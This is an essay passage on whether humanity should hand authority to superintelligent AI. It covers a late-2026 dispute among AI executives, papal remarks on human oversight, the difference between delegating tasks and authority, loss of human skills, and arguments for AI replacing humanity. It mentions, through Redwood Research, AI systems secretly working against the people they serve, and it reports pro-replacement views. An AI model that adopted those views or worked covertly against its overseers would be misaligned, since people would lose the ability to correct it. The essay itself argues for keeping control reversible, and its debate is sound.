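The comparison also uses the word "control" loosely. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where the family lives. Children eventually make such decisions for themselves, while people under the care of a superintelligence might never do so. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the time and called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Elon Musk is less optimistic than Hinton and has said that people will become "like pet Labradors", much as Butler predicted in 1863.

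### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, executives at AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should give up control voluntarily. In a lecture that OpenAI published on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), Ball attacked what he saw as a widespread belief in the industry that machines will inevitably take over the running of society. He said people held this belief because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. According to a note on the essay, the views are his own.

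A week later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives and safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

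Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, had written that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a New York Times event he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society, which he opposed, with letting AI complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often supported. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives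 of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction answers most of the charge, since self-driving cars can save lives without governing anyone. It is harder to reconcile with his essay, which described, as only one possibility, an economy in which AI decides who gets what, and such decisions are a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

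Commentators disagree about whether Amodei was sincere. Mowshowitz finds the reply consistent with his other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. This figure is at best a rough guide, because Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing an essay on the subject in November.

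The companies' positions are closer than the argument suggested. All of them sell AI that does more and more work without supervision, and all say that people should stay in charge. One difference came at the end of the month, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal. Most of the methods that voters and shareholders use would be more likely to work if the gap in intelligence between AI and people stayed small. But AI's abilities are uneven, so the companies would first have to agree on what to measure.

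Pope Leo XIV addressed a group of AI scientists on 30 October. Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* that he wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He thought that many of the necessary ethical principles were already known, and that the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

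The Pope and Amodei do not necessarily disagree about decisions where lives are at stake, because human oversight does not require a person to make every decision. A regulator can oversee driverless cars by setting safety standards and taking unsafe cars off the road. The warning about personhood also matters for the argument about ownership, because if AI systems could own property in their own right, people could no longer count on owning the machines that had replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues likewise suggest restricting the assets that AI may own.

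### Tasks, authority and the possibility of taking control back

Someone who delegates a task decides what the result should be and can judge whether it is good enough, while delegating authority also lets another party decide what to aim for. Either kind may be easy or hard to reverse.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard or impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **A task** | AI edits a program, and an engineer can restore the old version | AI fires a missile at a target that an officer chose |
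| **Authority** | A city lets AI set bus routes and fares for a year, and keeps planners who could take over | A country gives AI the final say over its laws, including the law that gave it this power |

The four cases carry different risks, but public debate about AI often treats them all as the same loss of control. In the bus example, the AI has real authority, but residents can complain and the city can end the experiment. In the missile example, the AI only performs a task, but nobody can undo a mistake. Delegating authority irreversibly is the most dangerous case, because people could then no longer correct the AI's decisions or reverse their own decision to trust it.

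Scott Alexander, an influential blogger on AI, has written that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided that people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks how anyone could establish that it was, and at what point most of humanity would have consented. Making the handover permanent would also be disastrous if the AI were not fully aligned, and there would be little need for it if the AI were, since it would presumably return control if people later wanted it back. A supporter could answer that a way of taking control back might let a dictator seize it. This is a serious worry, but a country can require broad agreement for such a step without ruling it out.

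People can also lose the ability to take back work they have delegated to AI, without anyone deciding to give it up. A comment on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that keeping human institutions in existence is probably not enough, because people may lose the skills to run them. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology offers some early evidence from medicine. It examined doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline. Organisations could help people keep their skills by having them regularly do the work without AI, although this would cost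 money and competitors might not do the same.

The pressure to delegate may grow fastest in AI development itself. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, argues that refusing to defer to AI will become increasingly uncompetitive, and that people will be unable to control sufficiently capable systems. It therefore considers letting AI do nearly all the work of making its successors safe, including the strategic decisions. It says people should do this only with systems that are slightly more capable than the work requires and are not secretly working against them.

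Mowshowitz goes further and argues that the only stable alternative to a handover is not to build superintelligence, since every other plan he knows of is either worse or unlikely to last. This may be too pessimistic. If governments could cooperate well enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence, they might also be able to limit what people let it decide. But he has a good practical point, because inspectors can look for a few enormous training runs much more easily than they can check who really makes the decisions in millions of offices.

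### Would AI successors be a bad outcome?

A few people think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that people ought to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires only a fairly small sacrifice. He concluded that if people could create artificial beings with far better lives than human ones, they should leave the planet's resources to those beings and let humanity die out. Nobody would have to kill anyone, since people could stop having children.

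Others see AI as humanity's descendant. Teslo quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls humans "an intermediary step", like the small program that starts a computer and then makes way for a larger one. Supporters can point out that even without AI, people a thousand years from now will probably have values that would shock us, and that parents do not normally feel defeated when their children surpass them.

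Some people who would risk human extinction to build superintelligence do not want humanity to disappear. In an exchange quoted in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, Michael Druggan says that people and superintelligence would coexist peacefully in his ideal future, and that he does not regard extinction as good in itself. But he thinks superintelligence would be valuable enough to justify the risk. When someone replied that they would prefer their child to live, he called this "Selfish".

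That reply is unlikely to persuade many parents, and it does not address the objection that billions of people would face the risk without their consent. Parents can also care about both their own child and strangers, most of whose children would be in the same danger.

Another objection is that the successors might have no experiences at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a technologically advanced society with nobody in it who can enjoy anything. Shiller's argument depends on the successors having good lives, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system has a life that can go well or badly. Even successors that do have such lives might be miserable.

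If AI systems could have good lives, that would be a strong reason to create some and treat them well, but not necessarily to give up humanity's place, since the universe may have room for both. Shiller could answer that any resources people used would still do more good elsewhere, but this assumes that people should always give up what they have to whoever would benefit more from it, a principle few accept when the beneficiaries are other humans. Anyone still unsure has good reason to wait, because a later generation could choose to make way for AI, but nobody could reverse the decision once humanity had died out.
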